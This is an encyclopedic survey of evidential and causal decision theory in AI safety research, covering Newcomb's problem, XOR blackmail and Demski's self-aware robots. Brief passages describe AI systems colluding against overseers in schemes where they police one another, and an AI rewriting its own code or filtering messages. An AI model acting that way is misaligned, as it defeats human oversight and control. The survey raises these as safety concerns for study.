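# Evidential decision theory in AI safety and agent-foundations research

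## Evidential and causal choice, and why AI researchers took up the dispute

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. An agent that follows EDT considers how good it would be to learn that it had performed each available act, and performs the act that would be the best news. An agent that follows the main rival theory, causal decision theory (CDT), considers what each act would cause. The two theories agree about most everyday choices, but philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about the cases where they disagree. Some AI safety researchers joined the debate from about 2008, because conditions that look far-fetched for a human are fairly ordinary for a computer program.

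### Two ways to weigh an act

Both theories have the agent score each act by its expected utility. Every possible outcome o has a utility u(o), a number for how much the agent wants it, and the score of an act is the average of these numbers, with the probabilities of the outcomes as weights. The disagreement is about which probabilities to use. EDT takes ordinary conditional probabilities:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

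Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent performs act a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. V(a) is the *conditional expected utility* of the act. CDT has the same sum with different weights:

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, set out the steps: draw the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, cut every arrow into the agent's act, set the act to a, and follow the arrows forward to see what changes. Anything not downstream of the act keeps its earlier probability. Some other philosophical versions of CDT use counterfactual suppositions ("what would happen if I did a?") instead of graphs. The versions may not be strictly equivalent, but they agree on the cases below.

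Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun if she does not study, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled whatever she does, when her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. Both the evidential and causal formulas avoid this mistake, because studying raises her chance of passing. Schwarz remarks that evidential and causal theorists each accuse the other side of a similar mistake, which is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem.

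### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. The agent knows all this, wants only money, and cannot change what is already in the box.

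With utility equal to dollars, the evidential scores are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an evidential agent takes one box. For a causal agent the content of the opaque box does not lie downstream of the choice, and the chance that the box is full is some number p that stays the same for both acts:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

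U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

A causal agent takes both boxes, whatever p is. With these sums of money, an evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the million was already in the one-boxers' opaque boxes, so they would have left with $1,001,000 had they taken both. Schwarz illustrates the two-boxers' case with a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both, so the agent already knows what better-informed advice would be. Schwarz finds no consensus among philosophers, though Soares and Fallenstein describe CDT as the academic standard.

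### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of the same kind when the players are similar enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic programs that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each knows that the other is identical. Both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

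An evidential agent expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it cooperates. A causal agent reasons that its choice has no effect on the copy's. If p is the fixed probability that the copy cooperates, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the causal agent defects. Two causal agents therefore get 1 each, while two evidential agents get 2 each.

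An evidential agent can also cooperate with a player who is fairly similar to it but not an exact copy. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, cooperating has a conditional expected utility of 1.8 and defecting has 1.2. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates whenever the match rate is above 75%.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

EDT looks like the more profitable theory so far. The smoking lesion is the standard case on the other side. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer. A hidden condition, the lesion, causes both smoking and cancer by separate routes, and that is why smokers get cancer more often. The agent mildly enjoys smoking and badly wants to avoid cancer. In Schwarz's version, smoking without cancer has utility 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given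 smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Then:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

An evidential agent apparently abstains from smoking, giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. A causal agent smokes, since smoking is better by 1 whether or not the agent will get cancer. Most people side with the causal agent in this case.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) replaces smoking with chewing gum, because readers find it hard to forget that real cigarettes cause cancer. In his version, chewing gum lowers the risk of dying from a throat abscess from 99% to 89% among carriers of a certain gene, and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. But carriers chew more gum, so a person's decision to chew is still evidence that they are at higher risk.

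The usual reply on behalf of EDT is the *tickle defence*. The lesion presumably causes smoking by causing a desire to smoke, and the agent can feel whether it has that desire (the "tickle"). The desire is already evidence about the lesion, and acting on the desire adds no more. Imagine 1,600 people, half of whom feel the desire, with these rates of cancer:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Feels the desire | 0.9 (630 of 700) | 0.9 (90 of 100) |
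| Does not feel it | 0.1 (10 of 100) | 0.1 (70 of 700) |
| Everyone | 0.8 (640 of 800) | 0.2 (160 of 800) |

In the population as a whole, the probability of cancer is still 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for abstainers. But among people who feel the desire, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to get cancer, and the same is true among people who do not feel it. In statistical terms, the desire *screens off* smoking from cancer. The overall gap arises only because most smokers feel the desire and most abstainers do not. An agent that feels the desire should therefore use a cancer probability of 0.9 for both acts. Smoking then scores −8 and abstaining −9, so the evidential agent smokes, as the causal agent does.

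In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on the philosopher Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT, Schwarz points out that this reply assumes that the lesion works through the desire and that the agent knows its own desires. The second assumption worries him more, because an agent can choose whatever maximises its expected utility without being able to report its utilities. Decision theory therefore doesn't guarantee the self-knowledge that the reply needs.

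It is also unclear which cases the defence covers. Yudkowsky notes that the philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed it, concluded that a self-aware evidential agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem too. If that is right, the defence lets EDT recommend smoking in the lesion problem, but EDT then no longer recommends one-boxing, which is what attracted one-boxers to it. Many people would like to smoke and also take one box, and Yudkowsky thinks a difference between the cases supports them. An agent that could bind itself in advance would gain by committing to one-box, because the predictor would then fill the box, but it would gain nothing by committing not to smoke.

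### Why the question arose for machines

A program can face something close to Newcomb's predictor, which no human has met. Its operators can run many copies of it, another party can simulate it beforehand, and anyone with access to the code can read it. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about both source code and model weights, and expect AI systems to face such situations often. The prediction need not be perfect. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI is in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice 90% of the time.

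One safety worry does not depend on which theory is correct. Some proposals for controlling AI have several systems police one another, in the hope that each will find it best to act against the others when they misbehave. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents which treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose might instead cooperate with each other against their overseers. A developer who relies on such a scheme needs to know how its systems choose.

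Both formulas also have problems when a program reasons about its own code. A deterministic program performs exactly one act. If it could work out which one, every other act would have probability zero, and P(o | a) is undefined when a has probability zero. CDT needs a causal graph in which the act is a single node, but Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate description of the machine contains many transistors and no such node. In practice, a program often cannot compute its own choice ahead of time, so it has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what it knows.

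Yudkowsky came to the dispute through self-modifying AI, which he gave as his field in his 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He argued there that an AI built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it expected to face a problem like Newcomb's. Causal reasoning itself favours the rewrite, since a change made before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky counted this against CDT, on the principle that "Rational agents should WIN". The causal theorist James Joyce, whom he quotes, argues that a two-boxer can wish to have been the one-boxing type and still think that taking both boxes was right, because the wish is for better options. But an AI with access to its own code, unlike a person, can act on that wish, and its designers would want to know beforehand what it will turn itself into. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*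 describes this sort of self-modification as inherently risky. More recently, Demski's *Understanding Trust* has used the same idea as a test of rationality, on which a theory is in some sense inconsistent if its own standards favour switching to another. CDT fails this test on Newcomb's problem.

In a comment under *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), the computer engineer Wei Dai recalls writing in 1997 about how people should handle probabilities once minds can be copied, with no interest in AI at the time. Dai's August 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the place of an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed, and must produce an output. Any other program that runs the same code on the same input will produce the same output, so the algorithm should count the effects of all those outputs as consequences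 of its choice.

Within days Yudkowsky answered with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which illustrates the same idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus. Both are computing 123 × 456. A person who knows exactly how each is built, but has not done the multiplication, can learn what the Venus calculator shows by looking at the one on Mars, even though no signal has passed between them.

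The Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, also by Soares and Fallenstein, lists decision theory among four topics in the design of highly reliable agents. They argue that testing alone cannot show that a very capable system will behave well in situations nobody foresaw, and that researchers should be able to say what a good decision is before they build a machine to approximate one. They compare this to chess, where Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that searches the full tree of possible moves. No machine could complete that search, but describing it helped people understand the practical programs.

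Rob Bensinger explains in *Comment on decision theory* that the puzzles interested MIRI as signs of gaps in the current understanding of good reasoning. MIRI did not expect engineers to install a finished decision theory in an AI. Some readers doubted that the gaps were real. One commenter on Dai's 2012 list objected that an engineer with two identical controllers driving two robot arms treats the controllers as one variable, and that the puzzle about causation comes from philosophers' habits. That approach works when one designer controls both machines, but it helps less when a program has to judge how closely a stranger's code resembles its own. Dai has since become less hopeful about a solution, and wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that most of the problems this line of work uncovered are still wide open.

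Much of the later argument is over four claims. Critics of EDT hold that others can exploit an evidential agent by making acts that harm it evidence of good outcomes. Followers of Eells hold that evidential and causal agents choose alike once they know themselves well enough. Some defenders of EDT hold that an agent should use it to choose a whole policy, a rule that fixes an act for every possible observation, before observing anything (*updateless choice*). MIRI's functional decision theory rests on the claim that similar agents' choices depend on each other because the agents compute the same function, and that neither evidence nor physical causation captures this dependence.

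## The charge that evidential agents can be exploited and prefer not to know

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant that an evidential agent will choose an act because it is a sign of something good, even when the act does nothing to cause it. The smoking lesion is the usual illustration, but it works poorly for machines. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI thought that an AI would know its own utility function, so the tickle defence would apply and it would smoke. Fallenstein and Nate Soares therefore looked for a case where an agent knows its own goals perfectly and still pays for good news.

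### XOR blackmail

In the case Soares and Fallenstein called "evidential blackmail", an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at one of the companies it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An AI researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher has a reputation for honesty, has the agent's source code, and can predict perfectly how the agent will respond to a message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay $100 million on receiving it, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million, without revealing whether there is a scandal.

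An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The researcher foresees this and sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. On average, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million, and an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million.

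The case is now usually called "XOR blackmail", after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, replace the scandal with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour of an infestation that would cost her $1,000,000, and the sender of the letter asks for $1,000. Yudkowsky, in an entry on the *termite dilemma*, objects that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail, because the sender makes no threat. In his version, the sender even states in the letter that she did not put the termites there.

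Smaller numbers make the sum easier to follow. Suppose that the disaster has probability 0.01 and costs 2, that the letter asks for 1, and that the predictor is perfect. Once the letter has arrived, the evidential scores are:

V(pay) = −1

V(refuse) = −2

Now take 10,000 agents that would pay and 10,000 that would refuse, and count what happens to all of them:

| | Agents that pay | Agents that refuse |
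|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 100, no letter, each loses 2 | 100, letter, each loses 2 |
| No disaster | 9,900, letter, each loses 1 | 9,900, no letter, no loss |
| Average loss among those with a letter | 1 | 2 |
| Average loss among all | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Disasters are equally common in the two columns. Being willing to pay affects only when the letter comes. If a predictor repeated the trick every day, an evidential agent would get a letter on 99% of days. Each letter would turn out to be true, so the agent would have no reason from experience to stop paying.

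The predictor need not be perfect, but how accurate she must be depends on the size of the payment relative to the loss. Suppose she is equally likely to be wrong about payers and refusers. In the example above, she must be right more than 99% of the time for an evidential agent to pay. At 90% accuracy, she would mistakenly send many letters to refusers, and only about 8% of the refusers with a letter would have suffered the disaster, so an evidential agent would refuse. In the termite case, however, the payment is a thousandth of the loss. If 1% of houses have termites, an evidential owner would pay even if the predictor were right only 52% of the time.

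Causal agents refuse, since paying cannot remove termites, but other schemes can exploit them. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a researcher who has written a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only when sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent pays, and the researcher, knowing this, releases it. An evidential agent would also pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, add two scenarios in which causal agents voluntarily lose money. So the fact that evidential agents can be exploited isn't enough to reject EDT. XOR blackmail is especially embarrassing for EDT because the agent gets nothing for its money, whereas paying in the virus case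 at least stops the virus.

### Paying, refusing and binding oneself

Soares and Fallenstein say that the tickle defence does not help here, but one of the first readers of the case tried it anyway. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be sure that it is the kind that pays. Then it is sure that the researcher predicted payment, and it still believes this when it imagines refusing. Refusing is no longer evidence of a disaster, and it saves the money. So the agent refuses, which contradicts the assumption that it is the kind that pays.

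The same reader saw a way this could fail. Some designs for agents that reason about their own code include a "chicken rule", which says that if the agent can prove which act it will take, it takes a different one. As long as its reasoning is consistent, the agent can then never prove what it will do, so it considers both acts possible. It cannot be sure that it will pay, but it still knows that the researcher predicts correctly. Refusing is therefore still evidence that the researcher predicted a refusal, and so evidence of a disaster, which leads the agent to pay.

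This objection looks right if the agent knows that the predictor is perfect. The prediction then matches the act itself, and no fact about the agent's inclinations can screen off the act from the prediction. The tickle defence is more likely to work against a predictor who relies on the agent's inclinations and would miss a last-minute change of mind.

An evidentialist can also accept the verdict. The agent knows that it has a letter, and among agents with letters the payers lose less. Levinstein and Soares expect some of their readers to find this reasoning attractive. But an evidentialist who accepts it can no longer use a popular argument for EDT, that one-boxers end up richer, as a general argument for the theory. Causal theorists reply to that argument, as *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes, that one-boxers are merely in better situations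 to begin with, and that the fair comparison is between people whose boxes hold the same amounts. In XOR blackmail, it is the evidentialist who wants to restrict the comparison, to agents who have a letter, while the critic compares total losses across all agents. The evidentialist is not being inconsistent, because the blackmailed agent knows that it has a letter, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem does not know what is in the box.

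Paying when the outcome is already settled may not be the mistake in XOR blackmail, because paying seems more reasonable in a variant where the outcome is also settled. Suppose the predictor sends everyone a letter, and has already put termites in the houses of those she expected to refuse to pay. Paying still does nothing to the termites, but payers lose 1 and refusers lose 2. Because everyone gets the letter, payers do better however one counts. This variant is much closer to Newcomb's problem. In XOR blackmail, the agent's disposition affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the disaster happens, and an evidential agent takes the letter as given.

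An evidential agent that hears of the scheme before any letter comes wants to stay out of it. Its average loss is 1.01 if it is able to pay and 0.02 if it is not, so it would spend up to 0.99 to make itself unable to pay. It might block the researcher's calls and send the researcher's emails to spam. This is less foolish than paying, but it is still odd for an agent to handicap itself when it could refuse. Causal agents do something similar, however, when they bind themselves to one-box before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction.

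An agent must foresee a situation to bind itself in advance, and the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's story may not have foreseen this one, since the message itself explains the procedure. After reading it, the agent no longer wants to become a refuser, because becoming one would be evidence of a disaster. Only an outsider can then see the harm, or the agent itself if it could disregard the message's arrival. Choosing a whole policy before any observation would have the same effect as binding itself, without a special commitment, though that proposal has its own difficulties.

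### Paying to avoid free information

Evidential agents do not hide from bad news in general, although Lewis's remark that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" suggests that they do. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that her candidate lost yesterday's election gains nothing by leaving the newspaper unread, because the probability of a loss, given that she does not read it, is still 70%. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Arif Ahmed that EDT does not recommend taking a pill to make oneself believe that everything is fine. An evidential agent pays to stay ignorant only in more specialised cases.

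The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate his theorem with a bet on a horse that wins or loses $1. The horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse wins 80% of the time after a forecast of a win and 20% of the time after a forecast of a loss. Someone who listens to the tip bets only when the forecast is a win, and expects to make 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = $0.30. If the tip had been useless, the listener could have ignored it.

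Good's proof assumes that looking does not affect anything on which the success of the later choice depends, and that the agent will update and choose rationally afterwards. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, works out what else an evidential agent needs. Let L be looking first, N choosing without looking, A any of the available acts, and E any answer that looking might give. One of his conditions is:

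P(E | N and A) = P(E | L), for every A and every E

For an evidential agent that will choose rationally afterwards, looking at the answer to a question before acting is at least as good as not looking if two conditions hold. First, each answer must be as likely given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent chooses any particular act without looking. Second, given the answer, each act must have the same prospects whether or not the agent looked. The first condition fails when looking is itself bad news about what the agent will find, and an evidential agent may then refuse to look.

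Schwarz's example is Newcomb's problem with an added offer to look inside the opaque box, where the predictor has taken the offer into account. An evidential agent that has seen the contents takes both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence of anything it cares about. An agent that looks will therefore take both boxes, so the predictor has very probably left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the expected payoff is $11,000 for looking and $990,000 for taking one box without looking. The evidential agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and would pay nothing to avoid looking.

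In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1, and an evidential agent pays. Isaacs and Levinstein do not hold this strongly against EDT. The agent can foresee that its later self will make a choice it now thinks is bad. It would rather commit itself to taking one box, but it cannot, and $1 is a small price for preventing the mistake.

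The philosopher Frank Arntzenius gives a similar case. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1, so on average the Yankees bet is worth 0.7 and the Red Sox bet −0.7. Suppose a reliable oracle first announces whether the agent will win its bet. If told it will win, the agent would rather win 2 than 1, and if told it will lose, it would rather lose 1 than 2. Either way, an evidential agent seems bound to bet on the Red Sox, so it should be willing to pay up to 1.4 not to hear the oracle.

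Isaacs and Levinstein are not fully convinced by this case, because predictions about whether bets will win are odd and the argument concerns only long-run losses. It is also doubtful that the agent could settle on the Red Sox. If the oracle has announced a loss, an agent that intends to bet on the Red Sox can infer that the Yankees will win. It then wants to bet on the Yankees, but that bet would win, contradicting the oracle's announcement.

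Causal agents can also refuse free information. In another of Schwarz's examples, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window to see whether it is raining, and $2 in a white box if she did not. The other box is empty. A causal agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it does not look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected this and will take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by its present beliefs. So it prefers not to look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes.

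Ahmed and Salow give an example that involves no predictor. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A quick glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring numbers, but the viewer cannot tell which three her evidence supports. If the hand points at 53, her evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. She will then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and she will lose. If the hand points at an even number, she will bet on odd and lose in the same way. Knowing this, she should not look before betting. The example depends on a disputed view about what people learn from inexact observation, but it does not depend on EDT. A critic of EDT therefore has to show that evidential agents avoid information for a bad reason, not just that they sometimes avoid it.

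### Isaacs and Levinstein's prisoner

Isaacs and Levinstein think they have found such a reason in a case where no later decision needs protecting. Captors hold a man, John, and secretly toss a fair coin. They will free him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a device shows him a coloured light in each of two rounds. After heads, the light is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%, and after tails the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. After each decision he forgets what happened, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

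Paying cannot change the coin. In the first round it only makes the second light uninformative, and in the second round it does nothing. If John refuses, he must assign probability 0.9 to tails. If he pays, he may be in the second round, where the light is uninformative because he paid in the first and has forgotten doing so, so red is weaker evidence of tails. To get an exact figure, Isaacs and Levinstein add another coin toss that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. The probability of torture is then about 0.867 if he pays, and still 0.9 if he refuses. An evidential agent that would give more than about $61 to escape the torture will think this reduction worth $2, the total if it pays in both rounds.

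The average results for 100 prisoners of each kind show where the good news comes from:

| | Refuse | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by prisoners who face torture | 90 | 94.5 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners who will go free | 10 | 14.5 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 0.9 | 0.867 |
| Prisoners who face torture | 50 | 50 |
| Total paid | $0 | $109 |

The payers have bought more false alarms, which make any one red light less worrying but leave just as many prisoners facing torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends random false warnings. An evidential agent would not pay that fee for future warnings, because its risk of migraines would stay the same. But on receiving a warning, it would be glad to learn that it had paid the fee in the past. John likewise pays now because paying is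 evidence that he paid before.

The case is stronger than XOR blackmail in some ways. It requires only someone who knows that he will act the same way twice, rather than an extraordinary predictor. It also turns the argument from riches against EDT, because those who do not pay foreseeably do better on average, and unequal opportunities cannot explain the difference.

Evidentialists have a few possible replies. Some philosophers hold that information about one's own place in time should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. On that view, seeing red tells John only that he sees red at least once, the probability of torture is about 0.84 whether he pays or not, and an evidential agent keeps its dollar. This works for the original version, but not for the version with bright and dim lights. Anyone who thinks that forgetting is itself a failure of rationality can replace the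 two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike. (Conitzer has a related case of uncertainty about one's place in time, in which evidential agents accept bets that together guarantee a loss.)

A more promising reply is to require *ratifiability*, meaning that a choice must still look best once the agent knows they will make it. If John is sure that he pays whenever he sees red, he already believes that an earlier payment may have rigged the light, so paying another dollar looks like a waste. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that this requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they are sceptical of it because it sometimes rules out every available act. They also say that their target is EDT in its classic form.

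They also call it obvious that the tickle defence fails here, since the evidence comes from what John actually chooses and not from any feeling beforehand. That follows if his two choices are certain to match regardless of what he feels. It is less obvious if they match only because he has the same inclination each time. If John could notice that inclination, he could already infer what he probably did in the other round, and paying would add little evidence.

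Before the first round, an evidential John would agree with his critics. He can work out that being someone who pays will cost him $1.09 on average and will not affect the torture, so he would commit himself to refusing if he could. Once he has seen red, he no longer foresees any loss, whereas an agent that pays to keep Newcomb's box closed does so *because* it foresees a loss. For a developer, this means that an evidential system has a reason to filter its messages, commit itself in advance or rewrite its code if it foresees harm from its own way of choosing. If only an outsider sees the harm, the system will go on paying. An agent that is unsure of its own goals might likewise give up something harmless to avoid learning what kind of agent it is.

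### Learning how similar another agent is

An evidential agent may cooperate with another agent because they are similar, so it matters whether the first agent would want to learn how similar they are. Lukas Finnveden takes up this question in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023). Finnveden assumes that nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choice, which rules out the predictors discussed above. The agents' choices are correlated only because the agents may be following similar algorithms.

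Finnveden measures one agent's "influence" on another by how much more likely the other is to cooperate given that the first cooperates than given that it does not. This influence is not causal. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Cooperating then brings an expected $1.50 for $1 if the influence is 0.5, but only $0.30 if it is 0.1. Suppose also that the two figures are equally likely, and that each agent has a button that reveals which is correct. Cooperating without pressing the button loses $0.10 on average. Pressing it and cooperating only if the influence is high gains an average of $0.25, minus the cost of the button, so both agents want to press it if it is cheap enough. Finnveden finds that in symmetrical cases like this, evidential agents look for evidence in much the way common sense suggests.

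Asymmetrical cases are stranger. Suppose that Alice has influence on Bob, Bob on Carol, and Carol on Alice, but not in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice gains nothing by sending money to Bob, because that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol. She should send money to Carol, who has influence on her, because then Bob is more likely to send money to Alice, who has influence on him. With an influence of 0.5 at each step, her expected gain is $0.50 after subtracting the $1 she pays.

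Now suppose that each influence is really either complete or absent, with equal probability, and that a 10-cent button reveals which. Alice does better to check whether Carol has influence on her than to check whether she has influence on Bob. If she checks her influence on Bob and pays only when she has it, she halves what she pays. But Bob follows the same rule and checks his influence on Carol, so he too pays only half the time, and Alice's expected gain falls to $0.15. If she instead checks whether Carol has influence on her, and pays Carol only in that case, Bob checks whether Alice has influence on him and pays whenever she does. Her expected gain then rises to $0.90. Finnveden concludes that, under these assumptions, evidential agents want to know who can influence them, and care about whom they can influence only so far as it bears on that, a conclusion Finnveden calls "quite wild".

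These figures assume that all three can commit to a rule before pressing any buttons. An evidential agent that decides afresh after each new piece of evidence has more reason to avoid some of it. Evidence can change whom the agent resembles, so Alice's later self may work for the benefit of agents who have no connection with the present Alice, which the present Alice has no reason to want. Some evidence also removes influence altogether. If Alice takes her own choice as known when she estimates Carol's influence on it, her estimate is always zero. Finnveden shows that evidence is safer in this respect when it does not come from Alice's choice or its effects. Such evidence can raise or lower her estimate of Carol's influence, but it does not change the estimate on average.

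An agent can also learn too much about its bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and both would do well if the winner helped the other. As long as neither knows who will win, each has a reason to commit to this. If Alice learns that she is the winner before committing, she may lose that reason. If she follows evidential decision theory and foresees this, she would prefer not to find out until she has committed.

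## Whether a self-aware evidential agent would smoke

Some researchers think the smoking lesion was never a good objection to EDT, because the tickle defence, read carefully, answers it. Abram Demski, who has worked on the question the most, for some time regarded XOR blackmail as the main effective argument against EDT. Demski then tried to repair the smoking lesion objection, and the attempt led to a proof that evidential and causal agents with enough self-knowledge choose alike. Evidential agents with that self-knowledge correctly choose to smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

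### A correlation that evidential agents would remove

The smoking lesion problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more than other people. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017), Demski complains that the problem is ill-posed, because this cannot be true if everyone follows EDT. If they all have the same beliefs and the same mild liking for smoking, they all make the same choice, so a person's choice is not evidence about whether they have the lesion.

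In Schwarz's version, half of the population gets cancer, and smoking has no effect on this. Suppose everyone abstains except a few people who smoke by accident. The accidental smokers get cancer as often as anyone else, so the probability of cancer is 0.5 for both acts. Smoking then scores −4 and abstaining −5, so an evidential agent that knows this will smoke. If everyone smokes except a few accidental abstainers, the scores are the same, and everyone keeps smoking. The original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 can only come from a population in which some people choose in another way.

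Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reaches the same conclusion with a structural-equation model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a random term. A person's act A depends on their decision theory D, their beliefs M, the lesion G and a random term ε:

A = f(D, M, G, ε)

If someone follows EDT or CDT, D and M determine whether they smoke, so G makes no further difference. The lesion can affect smoking only if some people follow neither theory, or if it changes people's beliefs or their decision theory.

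An agent that knows it follows EDT has little reason to think it is typical of the ordinary people the statistics describe. If the lesion makes other people smoke through cravings and impulses, their smoking is poor evidence about someone who smokes after calculating expected utilities. A critic of EDT might reply that the agent is still a member of the population, but the critic's objection works only if the agent doesn't know something important about how it chooses.

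### Robots that do not know what they like

The robots in Demski's repaired case are such agents. Each has two modules. The first holds the robot's beliefs but has no information about its utility function. The second has the utility function and uses the first module's probabilities to score the available acts. The first module cannot observe the second at work, so the robot never gets the "tickle" that would be evidence of its utility function.

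The factory has made two kinds of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them and only them, whether or not they smoke. Each robot knows all this but doesn't know which kind it is.

A causal smoke-lover thinks it has a 0.5 chance of being destroyed whatever it does. Smoking has an expected utility of 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining has −50, so it smokes.

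The evidential calculation depends on how often each kind of robot smokes. Demski assumes *exploration*: each robot takes each act with at least some tiny probability ε, so that there is always something to condition on. The robots that dislike smoking never have a reason to do it, so they smoke with probability ε. Suppose the smoke-lovers smoke k times as often, with probability kε. Then:

P(destroyed | smoke) = 0.5kε / (0.5kε + 0.5ε) = k / (k + 1)

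As long as nearly all the robots abstain, abstaining says almost nothing about which kind a robot is, and P(destroyed | abstain) is about 0.5. For an evidential smoke-lover:

V(smoke) = 10 − 100k / (k + 1)

V(abstain) = −50

If k were 1, smoking would not be evidence of anything. It would score −40, and the smoke-lovers would start to smoke more. If they smoked nearly all the time, smoking would score about −90 and abstaining about 0, so they would stop. They settle where the two scores are equal, which requires k / (k + 1) = 0.6, so k = 1.5. Evidential smoke-lovers therefore smoke at only 1.5 times the exploration rate, which is hardly ever. The other robots score smoking at −61 and abstaining at −50, so they have no reason to change.

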